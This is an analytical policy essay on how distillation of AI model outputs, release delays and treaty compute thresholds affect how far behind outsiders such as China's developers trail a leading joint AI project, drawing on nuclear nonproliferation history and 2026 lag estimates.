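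Some of the causation behind this finding may run the other way, because a government that already wants the option of a bomb has a reason to seek civilian agreements. Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues responded to Fuhrmann in the same journal with *Civilian Nuclear Cooperation and the Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (2010). Kroenig's research, as Miller summarises it, ties proliferation to a narrower kind of help, namely bomb designs and technology for enriching uranium or extracting plutonium.

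Miller's own study covers nuclear energy programmes, meaning power reactors in operation or under construction. He found 28 countries that had such a programme and never pursued nuclear weapons. His other main comparisons are below.

| | With an energy programme | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of starting a weapons programme in a given year, 1954–2000 | 0.51% | 0.20% |
| Countries that got the bomb, among those that pursued it from 1954 | 4 of 9 | 3 of 8 |
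| American intelligence assessments that underestimated a weapons programme | 14.8% | 51.5% |
| Assessments that overestimated one | 48.1% | 15.2% |
| Years of pursuit in which the country faced American sanctions | 29% | 8.9% |

The first row's apparent support for Fuhrmann rests on only four cases, 0.51% of the 780 yearly observations. Once Miller allowed for wealth and industry, the odds were about 40% higher with an energy programme, but the difference was far from statistically significant. He acknowledges that such rare events make any effect hard to detect, so his result doesn't show that energy programmes are harmless.

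He suggests that two political effects offset the technical help. Foreign suppliers and visible reactors make a hidden weapons programme easier to find, and dependence on imports makes sanctions more painful. The intelligence figures fit the claim about detection, although they come only from declassified assessments. Analysts missed weapons programmes less often in countries with an energy programme, but they raised many more false alarms. A project that watched its customers closely might also raise false alarms and frighten honest states into wanting a backup.

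Fuhrmann and Miller could both be right, because they measured different things. Fuhrmann counted agreements, including many with countries that never began building a power reactor. Miller left out research reactors, which excludes CIRUS. Trained people and finished equipment stay in the country after relations break down, whereas a working power station usually needs continuing fuel supplies from abroad. The help that stays behind is more dangerous, and it includes a model's saved answers, which a state would keep after losing access.

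Dependence can give a supplier leverage, as it did in Taiwan. Taiwan began a nuclear weapons programme and then, in the 1970s, an energy programme that ran on American fuel. At a meeting in 1977, most of the officials present said Taiwan had to accept American demands, because nuclear plants would soon produce half of its electricity and the United States controlled the fuel. South Korea gave up its weapons programme in the same decade under similar pressure. Both countries also relied on the United States for defence, and Miller says threats to withdraw protection and aid played a key role. A rival such as China would not have that reason to give way.

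The cases of India, Pakistan and South Africa, which all built nuclear weapons, also support the doubts about enforcement. The United States sanctioned India and Pakistan in the late 1970s but waived the sanctions when they conflicted with other foreign policy goals. South Africa's leaders believed that giving up their weapons programme would not end the sanctions against them, which were also a response to apartheid, so the sanctions gave them little reason to stop.

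### Reactor fuel, enrichment plants and AI models

Nuclear exporters sell fuel more readily than the technology that makes it. Low-enriched uranium runs a power station but can't be used in a bomb without further enrichment, and the buyer has to keep buying more. In the 1960s the United States kept the fuel's price low, partly to encourage countries to choose reactors that depended on it. An enrichment plant ends that dependence and can also produce material for weapons. The Carnegie Endowment (2017) describes the technology for enriching uranium and extracting plutonium as the bottleneck on the way to a bomb, and says the United States has tried to deny it even to its closest partners. In 2004 President George W. Bush proposed that suppliers stop selling this technology to any state that did not already have it, but the suppliers could not agree.

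In this comparison, access to a model is like nuclear fuel and the weights are like an enrichment plant. A project that sold cheap access and kept the weights to itself would follow the approach that worked best with Taiwan and South Korea.

The comparison with reactor fuel makes sharing access look safer than it is, because a reactor uses up its fuel while a customer can keep a model's answers indefinitely. Saved answers are more like spent fuel, which contains plutonium that a state needs a special plant to extract. Similarly, someone copying the model needs chips and a good base model to make use of the answers. But inspectors can count and seal spent fuel rods, and they can't do that with text, which a ministry can duplicate in seconds and store anywhere.

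The nuclear comparison also understates the risk of sharing weights. The owner of an enrichment plant still has to obtain uranium, enrich it and build a weapon, whereas a state that copies the weights already has the finished model. A power station can't be used as a bomb, but the same copied model could run a tax office and plan cyberattacks, so inspectors who found it could not tell from the model alone what the state intended.

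The two cases also differ greatly in timing. Building a bomb usually takes years, and Miller argues that even sanctions that fail to end a programme can slow it down until a new government or a better offer leads the state to reconsider. But a copier that has already saved enough of the models' answers can finish training its own model after the project closes its accounts.

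## How far behind copying leaves a follower today

China's AI developers are the best guide to how far behind a copier would end up, because they have collected American models' answers in bulk and released models that anyone can test. Most estimates from 2026 put them between four and nine months behind. Some of that spread is real disagreement, but much of it comes from people using "the gap" to refer to different measurements.

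### Four lags for one pair of developers

scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, separates two questions. A backward-looking lag is how long ago the leader had the ability that the follower has now. A forward-looking lag is how long the follower takes to reach what the leader has now, which nobody can know yet, so it is a forecast. Either can start on the day the leader released its model or on the day it finished it.

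Suppose the leader releases a model scoring 150 on 1 February and another scoring 160 on 1 June. On 1 July the follower releases its first model to score 150. Its scores have been rising by 15 points a year, so it should reach 160 eight months later, on 1 March. The leader finishes each model two months before releasing it, while the follower releases each model as soon as it is finished.

| | From the leader's release | From the leader's completion |
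|---|---|---|
| Backward-looking lag (at a score of 150) | 5 months | 7 months |
| Forward-looking lag (at a score of 160) | 9 months | 11 months |

All four numbers are correct. The rows differ because the leader gained its last ten points in four months, while the follower needs eight months to gain as many. If both improved at the same steady rate, the rows would be identical. The right-hand column shows a monopoly's lead, since a project that keeps a finished model to itself is already ahead.

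The choice of date matters just as much with real models. Anthropic's staff could use Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, the company launched it on 7 April, and Fable 5, which scores about the same, went on sale on 9 June. The trend line that scaling01 fitted in July projects that Chinese models will match Mythos Preview around 7 March 2027. The forward-looking lag is therefore a little over twelve months from staff access, eleven months from the launch, or nine months from the release of Fable 5. The trend is also uncertain, and the 90% range for the lag from April runs from under nine months to more than fourteen.

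### The measurements

Epoch AI combines many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). As scaling01 explains, the index gives each model an ability c and each test a difficulty d and a slope s. It then chooses these numbers so that the formula

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(c − d)))

comes as close as possible to the scores the models got. A model whose ability equals a test's difficulty should score 50%, and a steep slope means that the test separates models of similar ability sharply. Epoch can then compare models that took different tests.

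Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured only cyber skills. It gave models single tasks, such as finding security flaws and analysing encryption, and longer attacks to carry out on their own, according to *Kinas AI-utvecklare knappar in* from the Swedish outlet Dagens PS. NDTV gives AISI's results for two Chinese models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* reports that CAISI, an American government centre, also tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, on subjects that included abstract reasoning, mathematics and software.

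Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, compared open-weight models (whose weights anyone can download) with closed ones using data from METR. METR is a research group that measures the length of tasks a model can complete half the time, where length is the time a human would need. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports the result, which agrees with Epoch's estimate of four months for open-weight models. The last row of the table comes from Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat*. Most of these figures measure past gaps, counted from public release.

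| Who measured | What they compared | When | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chinese and American models, on the ECI | Data including December 2025 | 7 on average, between 4 and 14 |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5, several subjects | Spring 2026 | 8 |
| AISI | GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4 Pro and closed models, cyber tasks | July 2026 | 4 to 7 (6 to 10 for most of 2025) |
| scaling01 | Kimi K3 and American models, on the ECI | July 2026 | 4.4 to 5.3 |
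| Mozilla | Open-weight and closed models, length of task | Data to 1 September 2026 | 4.4 |
| Epoch AI | GLM-5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5 | Autumn 2026 | 6 to 7 |

The two government bodies' results are closer than they look, since AISI's range covers two models and seven months is little different from eight. But AISI saw the gap closing, while CAISI saw it widening. The Decoder suspects CAISI of having a political agenda. Mozilla, which advocates open models, has one too, and its chief technology officer described its report as partly advocacy. Mozilla estimates that the length of task open models can handle doubles every 3.9 months, compared with every 5.5 months for closed models. If both rates held, open models would overtake closed ones in roughly a year.

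The latest reports suggest that the gap is widening. In Mozilla's data, the best open model trailed the closed leader by three points on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. By late November, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47. But the two gaps aren't comparable, because Artificial Analysis had since added tests on which Chinese models do worse. Tom's Hardware also says the lag could reach nine months, but that is a projection of what tighter chip rules and better defences against distillation might do.

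### What the scores leave out

Kimi K3, which Moonshot announced on 16 July 2026, still trailed the leading American models on several measures, though Axios ran the headline *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) the next day. On the Artificial Analysis index, which then gave 58% of its weight to agents and short programming problems, scaling01 puts K3's lag at about a month and a half. On the ECI, the lag is about five months. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, K3 was still behind GPT-5.2 Pro, a seven-month-old model. Moonshot's own list of 35 tests included none on cybersecurity, biology, chemistry or very long documents.

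A gap in scores also doesn't measure a gap in time. War on the Rocks, citing Stanford's AI Index, reports that the top American model's lead on the Arena leaderboard had shrunk from 17% in 2023 to 2.7%. If the leading models all score close together, a 2.7% gap may still represent several months of work.

Test scores describe one copy of a model and don't show how many copies its owner can run. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) estimated that the United States had about ten times China's computing power and could therefore field about ten times as many AI "employees", including ones that do AI research. Running a copied model also takes a lot of hardware. According to Tom's Hardware, Kimi K3's weights fill about 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla's configuration for serving it lists at least 64 AI chips. According to scaling01, K3 also reasons less efficiently than the American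 models, and American companies test for safety much more thoroughly before release, which could hide another month of their lead.

Those omissions make a follower look closer than it is, but an average can also hide a field where it has caught up. According to a White House memorandum of April 2026, models made by unauthorised distillation do not reproduce the original's full performance and appear comparable only on selected tests. Lebovic (2026) replied in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled* that this was no longer consistently true, citing GLM-5.1's cyber skills.

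### How many of the months come from copying

None of these measurements shows the effect of copying. That would require knowing how far behind the same developers would be without copying, which nobody can observe. In December 2026, the newsletter ChinaTalk judged that the best estimate so far came from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank.

According to IFP, the top American developers have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones, even counting what the Chinese rent abroad. Judging by how capabilities have risen with computing power in the past, that advantage should produce a lead of about 13 months. IFP estimates that distillation removes about 6.5 months of that lead. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* describes the same result as equivalent to Chinese companies having four times as many chips.

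These figures fit together if every doubling of computing power is worth the same number of months. Sixteen is four doublings, so each is worth 13 ÷ 4 = 3.25 months, and

lag = 3.25 × log₂(R / D)

where R is the leader's computing power divided by the follower's, and D is the number of times distillation multiplies what the follower's chips can achieve. With R at 16 and no distillation (D = 1), the lag is 13 months. With D at 4 it is 6.5. The formula is a reconstruction from the published figures, and IFP's own model may be more elaborate, but it shows how much depends on the two inputs. The second column uses a tenfold advantage, the round number that RAND and Epoch use.

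| Value of distillation (D) | Lag in months if R = 16 | Lag in months if R = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (none) | 13.0 | 10.8 |
| 2 | 9.8 | 7.5 |
| 4 | 6.5 | 4.3 |
| 8 | 3.3 | 1.0 |

D is the less certain input. ChinaTalk says that IFP calibrated it on evidence such as DeepSeek's experiments with R1, and calls that evidence scarce. Those experiments covered only fairly small student models and a few subjects. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) found that, for the same students, the compute saving depended heavily on the test. On GPQA Diamond's science questions, distillation replaced several times as much pretraining compute. On the mathematics set, Epoch reports a saving of multiple orders of magnitude, which means hundreds of times as much or more.

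Epoch therefore looked for broader evidence and found little. Olmo 3, an open model whose training included some distillation, beat the best open models of its size on several tests with a sixth of the training tokens. Other improvements contributed, so distillation reduced the tokens needed by at most a factor of six. OpenAI's "mini" models are probably several times smaller than the models OpenAI distilled them from, yet human voters preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5 mini only about 56% of the time. The minis do worse on tests that need a lot of remembered knowledge. Olmo 3 saved data and the minis saved parameters, and it isn't clear how either saving converts into computing power. Epoch concludes, in what it calls a weak guess, that distillation shrinks a tenfold gap severalfold without closing it. IFP's factor of four is compatible with that, but so is a factor of two, which would halve the months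 gained.

The conversion from computing power to months is a little easier to check. A follower with a sixteenth of the leader's computing power has to wait until the amount needed to reach the leader's old level falls sixteenfold. In the discussion of *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, a contributor estimated that this amount falls by a factor of 16 to 26 each year. If the follower's computing power stayed the same, the wait would be ten to twelve months, close to IFP's 13. The contributor thought the rate was too high, partly because developers are more likely to have tuned later models to the tests. The rate also comes from a period when followers were already learning from leaders, so the wait without any copying would be longer. Growth in the follower's chips would shorten it.

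Subtracting 6.5 from 13 leaves 6.5 months, almost exactly the lag that people measure. This match is weaker support than it seems, because any other mix of causes adding up to 6.5 months would leave the same remainder.

The agreement may also depend on whether the lag is counted from a model's completion or its release. ChinaTalk adds about two months to the measured lead, which makes the true lag about nine months, because Anthropic and OpenAI often hold their best models internally while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly. A compute advantage first affects when a model is finished. If IFP's 13 months run from completion, the followers have made up only about four months by every means combined, and distillation can't account for 6.5 months unless something else was holding them back. If the 13 months run from release, the two extra months are added to both lags, and the time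 the followers have made up doesn't change.

In the *Economist* article that the Hindustan Times republished, Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft gives a somewhat lower figure. He estimates that a gap of three to six months could almost double without distillation. Copying would then shorten the gap by a little under three to six months.

### What followers learn without an account

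ChinaTalk suspects that China gains more than 6.5 months from following the United States, because distillation is only one of the ways it benefits. It calls the whole effect "drafting", after the cyclist who rides in another's slipstream. American companies pay a premium for new training data and for the simulated tasks used in reinforcement learning. Followers can buy the same material months later, when the sellers offer it widely at much lower prices. They also read research blogs, hear gossip, and sometimes steal. Followers can do most of this without an account with the leader, so it belongs in the independent lag.

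Ideas also spread quickly. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2 within seven months of its release, and several companies built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's o1. But Epoch doubts that this can make up for a tenfold difference in computing power. Leaders also learn from followers, by reading their papers and hiring their staff, and a new method that makes both sides twice as efficient leaves a tenfold gap unchanged. A follower that understood a new method on the day of release would still need perhaps three months for a training run, and the leader would keep improving its models in that time. MiniMax and Zhipu (Z.ai) still use much more computing power on experiments than on final training runs, which suggests that they still have to do much of the research themselves.

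Distillation is different because it mostly helps one side. The leader has no better model to learn from.

### The case for Chinese engineering

Some writers think this account gives Chinese developers too little credit. In written congressional testimony in April 2026, Kyle Chan wrote that efficiency is much more central to their research than to American companies', largely out of necessity. Moonshot, for instance, built Kimi K2 Thinking to store its weights as four-bit numbers, which makes the model much cheaper to run. Chan lists distillation as another way of coping with scarce chips.

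Epoch credits DeepSeek with two important methods, one that saves memory and one that simplifies reinforcement learning. But DeepSeek published them, so American companies could use them too, and companies with more chips can run more experiments of their own. Good engineering explains why China has developers who can learn from a teacher model at all, but it explains less well why they would be closer to American companies than their supply of chips would suggest.

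A stronger objection is that followers could replace what distillation gives them. Interconnected, a newsletter whose writer visited most of China's leading AI developers in 2026, concluded that some of them copy because they lack good training data. China has no equivalent of the American firms that pay software engineers and consultants to write and grade examples. But such an industry is easy to enter and would grow if there were demand, so an end to distillation would be a "temporary setback". On this view, developers inside large technology companies hardly need to copy, because they have data from their own products. Anthropic has since attributed to Alibaba, one of those companies, the largest distillation campaign it has reported. That undermines the claim that large companies hardly need to copy, but not the argument that followers could find other sources of data. If that argument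 is right, followers would lose 6.5 months at first and later recover some of it.

At the other extreme, America First Policy Institute's *China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* treats the steady lag as a sign of copying. The best Chinese models have stayed a few months behind since early 2025, and the institute thinks a regular cycle of distillation and release explains this better than independent invention does. But the formula above also gives a steady lag whenever R and D stay the same, including when D is 1 and nobody copies anything. Epoch guesses that the compute gap has not changed much, and that this has kept the capability gap steady.

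The end of 2026 almost provided a real test. Anthropic and OpenAI made copying harder in the autumn. If distillation cuts half a year from Chinese developers' lag, that lag should start to grow as they run out of fresh answers. But the American government restricted their rented chips in November, so R rose at about the time D fell. Either change could explain a wider gap in 2027.

### Who is months behind

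The third premise, that a copy trails by months and not years, is true of the Chinese developers today, but it would be nearly true even without copying. By IFP's figures, distillation cuts their lag from about a year to about half a year. The evidence does not show that it can cut a lag of years to months.

Other outsiders would probably do worse than China's developers, who start with thousands of skilled engineers, strong base models, and a tenth to a sixteenth of the leaders' computing power. If the formula held at that scale, a country with a hundredth of the leader's computing power would be about 22 months behind on its own and 15 months behind with distillation. The 15-month figure assumes that the country's models would learn as much from each answer, but Epoch would be surprised if a student a hundred times smaller than its teacher could keep the same broad range of abilities.

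## How delayed release and limits on computing power would change the lag

China's developers work in a market where companies sell new models within weeks or months of finishing them, and no treaty limits the computing power a rival may use for training. A joint project could change both conditions by making outsiders wait for each model and holding them to a compute threshold.

### Adding a release delay

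In the simplest model, a follower has two ways to reach each level of capability. It can do its own research, or it can wait until the project opens the model to outsiders and then copy it. It arrives by whichever way is quicker:

lag = the smaller of (independent lag) and (release delay + copying time)

IFP's estimates for China, as ChinaTalk reports them, give an independent lag of roughly 13 months and a copying time of roughly 6.5 months. With no delay, the follower is 6.5 months behind, and with a three-month delay it is 9.5 months behind. A 6.5-month delay brings the lag to 13 months, so access no longer helps the follower. A longer delay leaves the lag at 13 months because it doesn't slow the follower's own research.

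ChinaTalk makes a similar argument about American companies. If learning from American models gives Chinese developers about six months of progress, and the companies hold each model back for an extra six months, the developers lose access to about six months of the newest models. ChinaTalk expects this to preserve the real gap and perhaps widen it. Customers comparing the models on sale wouldn't see the real gap. If the original is released 6.5 months after it is finished, and a copy arrives 13 months after the original was finished, the copy is only 6.5 months behind the release.

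Unlike the defences companies use now, delaying release doesn't depend on catching copiers. A copy made from a released model always arrives after the release, so if the project waited 12 months, a copier would be at least 12 months behind even if copying were instant.

### Where the simple model goes wrong

The formula assumes that the follower learns from only one model, which is released to everyone on the same day. Today's followers can learn from several companies' models, so if one company alone delayed its release, they would mostly copy its competitors instead. A monopoly would solve that problem, but the project's members would presumably use the model during the delay, and if a company in a member state sold its logs after a month, the delay would really be one month. One leak would be enough because, as CNAS points out, once one Chinese developer has acquired an American model's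 abilities, the others can distil from that developer's models.

The formula also assumes that copying is complete, but it can fall short. Epoch AI reports that a 32-billion-parameter model trained on R1's outputs scored 62.1% on GPQA Diamond, while R1 scored 71.5%. A follower has to make up any shortfall through its own research, which puts its lag between 6.5 and 13 months. The lag may also differ by subject. A follower that copied all of the project's programming skills but hardly any of its biology skills would be 6.5 months behind in programming and 13 in biology.

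Copying time also varies. Epoch assumes that a new training run takes about three months. Moonshot has brought out a major release every six months (Kimi K2 in July 2025, K2.5 in January 2026 and K3 in July 2026). If a developer on that schedule could use a teacher model's answers only in its next major run, copying would take three to nine months, because the teacher might open just after a run had started, leaving the developer to wait nearly six months for the next one. With a year between runs, which Moonshot expects if it loses its overseas computing power, copying would take three to fifteen months.

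Developers can shorten the wait by updating a model they already have. The Business Times reported that Z.AI released GLM-5.4 in November, building on an existing model with 750 billion parameters, while its planned flagship of about 3 trillion parameters was delayed. Kyle Chan told VOA that measures against distillation affect such intermediate releases first, whereas limits on rented computing power mainly hurt the large pretraining runs behind new flagships. Copying is therefore quick until the follower needs a new base model.

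A more serious problem for the project is that copying may get faster the longer outsiders wait. IFP calculated its 6.5 months from a gap in computing power, not by timing anyone copying a model. The follower may spend some of those months adding chips and improving its methods, which it can also do while waiting for the release. If collecting answers and training on them takes only three months, and everything else can happen during the delay, the lag rises much more slowly.

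| Release delay | Lag if all 6.5 months of copying come after release | Lag if only three months have to come after release |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.5 months | 6.5 months |
| 3 months | 9.5 months | 6.5 months |
| 6.5 months | 13 months | 9.5 months |
| 10 months | 13 months | 13 months |

On the less favourable assumption, a three-month delay achieves nothing, and the project has to wait ten months before access stops helping a copier. The published evidence doesn't show which column is more accurate. MiniMax's switch to a new Claude model within 24 hours shows that collection can start almost immediately, but not how long the rest of the copying process takes.

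### What the delay costs

Outsiders would get older models, which would give them less reason to cooperate. IFP says the length of software tasks AI can handle doubles roughly every seven months, and Mozilla estimated 5.5 months for closed models. At either rate, a state that received each model 6.5 months late could use it only for tasks about half as long as those the members' newest model could handle.

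The delay may not matter much for translation or routine paperwork. It would matter more to a software company competing with companies in member states, and most of all to a government worried about cyberattacks. IFP estimates that AI's cyber capabilities double about every five months, so a state defending its networks with a delayed model might face attackers with a considerably better one.

But even a delay that makes access useless for copying a model can let other states use the model before they could build it. With a 6.5-month delay, a state that would take 13 months to build the model alone still gets to use it 6.5 months early. Weaker states gain more. By the formula that fits IFP's figures, a country with a hundredth of the leader's computing power would need about 22 months alone and 15 with distillation. The same delay would cancel the benefit of copying for this country too,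 but would still let it use the model about 15 months before it could build one.

The delay therefore reduces the offer's value most for the few states that could race, which are the states the project most needs to accept it. If the delay reached 13 months, a state with China's present capacity would get nothing it could not already have built itself.

Outsiders would also worry about what members did with the newer model in the meantime. IFP warns that a growing gap between the models an AI company uses internally and those available to the public could concentrate power in the company. A release delay deliberately creates such a gap between the members and everyone else. The project could reassure outsiders by telling them what its unreleased models can do, but that would help rivals. Epoch describes a possible "four minute mile" effect, in which developers put more effort into reproducing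 a breakthrough once they know someone has achieved it.

### Proposals for staggered release

In a staggered release, a chosen group gets a model before everyone else. Something like this happened with Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic's staff could use months before ordinary customers got a model of similar ability.

In *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away*, Elbaum (2026) proposes a form of delayed release for the American military. The Defense Department would place liaison staff inside the leading AI companies to learn about new capabilities months before release. When they saw a large advance, the government would negotiate a period in which only the military could use the model. The National Security Council would provide legal cover for the delay, and an "overmatch premium" from defence funds would compensate the company for lost revenue.

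Elbaum builds on an executive order under which companies can choose to give the federal government access to some frontier models up to 30 days before public release. If this arrangement delayed a model's release by the full 30 days, a follower's lag would grow by a month under the simple formula.

Elbaum considers the objection that a head start is worth little if a rival can send hundreds of thousands of queries within days of a model's release. He answers that companies release new models every four to six months, so the United States would already be launching the next one by the time the rival's copy was ready. That may be enough for an army that only needs the better model, but it doesn't help a project meant to keep a particular capability from others, because the rival still gets a copy later.

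Delaying release would be easier for a joint project than for a company. As Elbaum notes, a company that delays risks losing its market position and staff, and falling behind rivals that face no such constraint. The joint project's members would mainly give up some income from outsiders.

*Sharing the AI Windfall* suggested serving outsiders a model one to three generations old. If a generation lasts four to six months, as Elbaum says, the delay would be four to eighteen months. A four-month delay might achieve little against China, and an eighteen-month delay would exceed China's independent lag. MacAskill's draft treaty sets no maximum delay, so a state deciding whether to sign would not know how old its models would be.

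### What a compute threshold doesn't count

The Frontier Model Forum says that a student model's abilities depend partly on how many of the teacher's outputs the copier obtains and partly on the compute available for training. A threshold limits only the compute, so it limits copying only loosely.

Fine-tuning on a set of examples the size of R1's would stay far below MacAskill's limit of 10^27 FLOP, and so would a much larger copying run. Epoch says MiniMax may have collected as many as 100 billion tokens from Claude. Training a trillion-parameter model on all of them would take about 6 × 10^23 FLOP, less than 1/1,600 of the limit.

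The threshold also doesn't count the computing power used to generate the answers, because the project's own data centres supply it. Under a treaty, a copier would therefore save part of its legal computing allowance as well as money.

Inspectors who count FLOP can't tell where the training data came from. A run that used 9 × 10^26 FLOP would be lawful whether the developer had trained on web pages or on ten years of a ministry's correspondence with the project's model.

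### A lawful outsider with a hundredth of the compute

The compute limit can still slow a copier down, because the copier needs a good base model and must train that under the limit too. An outsider that obeys the limit improves only as more efficient training reduces the compute needed to reach a given capability.

Suppose the project trains its models with 100 times the compute that outsiders may use, and efficiency grows *g*-fold a year for everyone. An outsider training at the limit can match one of the project's models after

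years = log(100 / D) / log(g)

where D is again the number of times distillation multiplies what the outsider's chips can achieve. The results below are illustrative arithmetic and not a published forecast.

| | Efficiency grows threefold a year | Efficiency grows sixfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| No copying (D = 1) | 4.2 years | 2.6 years |
| Copying gives a fixed fourfold saving (D = 4) | 2.9 years | 1.8 years |
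| Copying always halves the gap on a logarithmic scale (D = 10) | 2.1 years | 1.3 years |

IFP estimates that distillation gives a fourfold saving when the gap is 16-fold, and the two assumptions about copying extend that estimate in different ways. Copying might give a fourfold saving whatever the size of the gap, or it might always remove half of the doublings in the gap, which would be a tenfold saving for a hundredfold gap.

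A fixed saving is probably more accurate, since Epoch doubts that distillation gives even today's Chinese companies a tenfold saving. Even a fourfold saving may be too high an estimate, because developers usually divide extra compute between a bigger model and more data. The project's model might therefore be about ten times the size of the outsider's, and smaller student models learn less.

On these figures, a lawful outsider that copies is 15 to 35 months behind. The premise that a copy trails by months, not years, would then be wrong, or at best a stretch if the lag is 15 months. But access would shorten the project's lead by between nine months and two years, compared with 6.5 months for American companies today, because each doubling takes longer to make up when the outsider can't add computing power.

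The lags are so much longer than China's 13 months because a binding threshold stops growth in the computing power for any single model. With efficiency growing threefold a year and nothing else changing, a 16-fold gap would take two and a half years to close. Chinese developers have also been adding chips. If their computing power grew fourfold a year while efficiency grew threefold, they would gain twelvefold a year and close the gap in a little over 13 months.

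Other estimates give similar or shorter lags. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* equates a tenfold advantage in compute with one to two years. A hundredfold advantage is two tenfold steps, so it would equal two to four years, close to the table's figures without copying. IFP expects much less from computing power. It thinks raising the American advantage from about tenfold to well over a hundredfold would add "several months" to a lead of about eight months, and countering distillation might add about seven more. Its best case is a lead of over two years. Anthropic, which wants tighter controls, claims that acting against both distillation and evasion of the chip rules might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. IFP and Anthropic are writing about rivals that have accepted no limit on training, so their figures should be lower than those for a state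 that keeps to one.

The calculation treats capability as a single quantity, but a threshold could protect some subjects much less than others. If copying saved a hundredfold in some subject, as it seems to have done on Epoch's mathematics test, the formula would give a lag of zero, and the outsider would have to wait only for the release and its own training run. The threshold would then offer almost no protection in that subject, so protection would have to come from a release delay. It is unknown whether copying would save as much in hacking or weapons research.

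### How fast efficiency grows

The threefold rate comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), which used data from 2012 to 2023 and focused on pretraining. It treats better methods as increases in the "effective" size of the model and quantity of its data, and estimates how fast these grow each year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) gives three estimates: an Epoch finding that the necessary compute halves about every eight months, a guess of about fourfold a year from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and a study of prices that found about threefold.

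Those rates are probably too low for current models, because they leave out most of the recent gains from post-training. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of about tenfold a year for all training, with an 80% chance that the true rate is between twofold and fiftyfold. The table's sixfold rate is a middle value between threefold and tenfold. At tenfold, an outsider would need two years without copying, about 1.4 years if copying gave a fixed fourfold saving, and one year if it always halved the gap.

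Estimates of how quickly followers catch up are higher still. *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* tracked the least training compute that any model from 2023 to 2025 had needed to reach each score. That minimum fell 16-fold a year in the median trend and about 60-fold in a weighted average. The paper's forecast for the following year was about 20-fold, with an 80% range from twofold to 200-fold. At 20-fold, an outsider could make up a hundredfold difference in training compute in about a year and a half.

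That rate may already include distillation, since many of the models that reached a given score with the least training compute had stronger models to learn from. If so, reducing the lag again for distillation would count the same gain twice. Epoch gives the older example of DistilBERT, a small language model distilled from Google's BERT, which kept 97% of BERT's abilities and used 3% of its training compute. But Epoch also notes that some studies tried to leave out distilled models and still found very fast progress, so distillation can't easily explain all of it.

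A permanent threshold might itself slow the outsiders' efficiency growth, because some improvements help more in larger training runs. Epoch describes an experiment in which the Transformer, the design behind current language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times at 3 × 10^16. If much of the measured progress comes from such improvements, an outsider stuck at one size of run will miss part of it. After allowing for scale, the same research implies efficiency growth of only 2.23-fold a year, and at that rate a hundredfold gap would take nearly six years to close. The growth estimate depends on extrapolating from small experiments across five orders of magnitude, so Epoch doesn't rely on it heavily.

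The project could also lower the limit as methods improve, which both the MAGIC and Intelsat proposals allow. To hold lawful outsiders at a constant level, it would have to cut the limit as fast as efficiency grew. Starting from 10^27 FLOP, the limit would fall to about 4 × 10^25 after three years if efficiency tripled each year, and to about 5 × 10^24 if it grew sixfold each year. The copying run on 100 billion tokens would still be legal under either limit. Outsiders could also keep using base models trained before the cuts, unless the treaty required them to delete those models.

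### An outsider that breaks the limit

A state that broke the treaty could get much closer. If it trained with a tenth of the project's compute, ten times what it is allowed, and did no copying, it would be 2.1 years behind with threefold efficiency growth and 1.3 years behind with sixfold growth. If distillation cut the compute it needed to a quarter, the lag would fall to about ten months or six months, which is roughly how far behind China's developers are now.

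To keep its lag to months, a state would therefore probably have to break the compute limit as well as copy the project's models. The limit is much easier to police than copying, because a training run above it needs a large data centre. IFP suggests looking for undeclared data centres with satellite images, infrared sensors, intercepted communications and records of where AI chips have gone. Under MacAskill's draft treaty, a state would also lose its good standing for an unauthorised run, but not for copying alone.

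However, the state could lawfully save answers from the project's models for years and exceed the computing limit only once, in a training run that might take three months. MacAskill's scheme makes this harder by denying frontier chips to non-members, so the state would need to have made, smuggled or kept enough of them. If it had, the run might finish while the members were still gathering evidence for a vote on the state's standing. The release delay would still leave the state behind, because its newest answers would come from a model the project had finished months earlier.

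## What a lead of months is worth to the project

A monopoly can serve several purposes, and they call for leads of very different lengths. The objection's last premise, that a monopoly fails in its purpose if its imitators trail by months, therefore depends on the purpose. Seven months might cover two short pauses for safety testing, but it would probably not be long enough to replace the control equipment in a country's power stations. A government that feared the project itself might think seven months was too long.

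### Spending the lead on a pause

In the note for Forethought, MacAskill wants the project to pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than anyone would otherwise attempt, so that it can go slowly at crucial points. He accepts that this would bring AGI sooner, and says he would gladly make that trade if the developers could then stop and start.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks the lead limits any such slowdown. He writes in an essay that if democracies slow down by more than their companies' lead, Chinese projects that kept going would overtake them. Zilan Qian, a researcher at GovAI, quotes the essay in ChinaTalk.

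Each month that the leader pauses while the follower keeps working takes a month off the lead. A project 6.5 months ahead could take two three-month pauses and still be two weeks ahead. A third would let the follower pass it, unless the project had pulled further ahead in the meantime.

MacAskill's larger training runs are one way to extend the project's lead. In the formula that fits IFP's estimates, each doubling of the leader's advantage in computing power adds 3.25 months to the lead. Runs three times larger would therefore add about five months, and runs ten times larger about eleven. The project would gain those months only once, and only if its rivals didn't increase their own spending in response.

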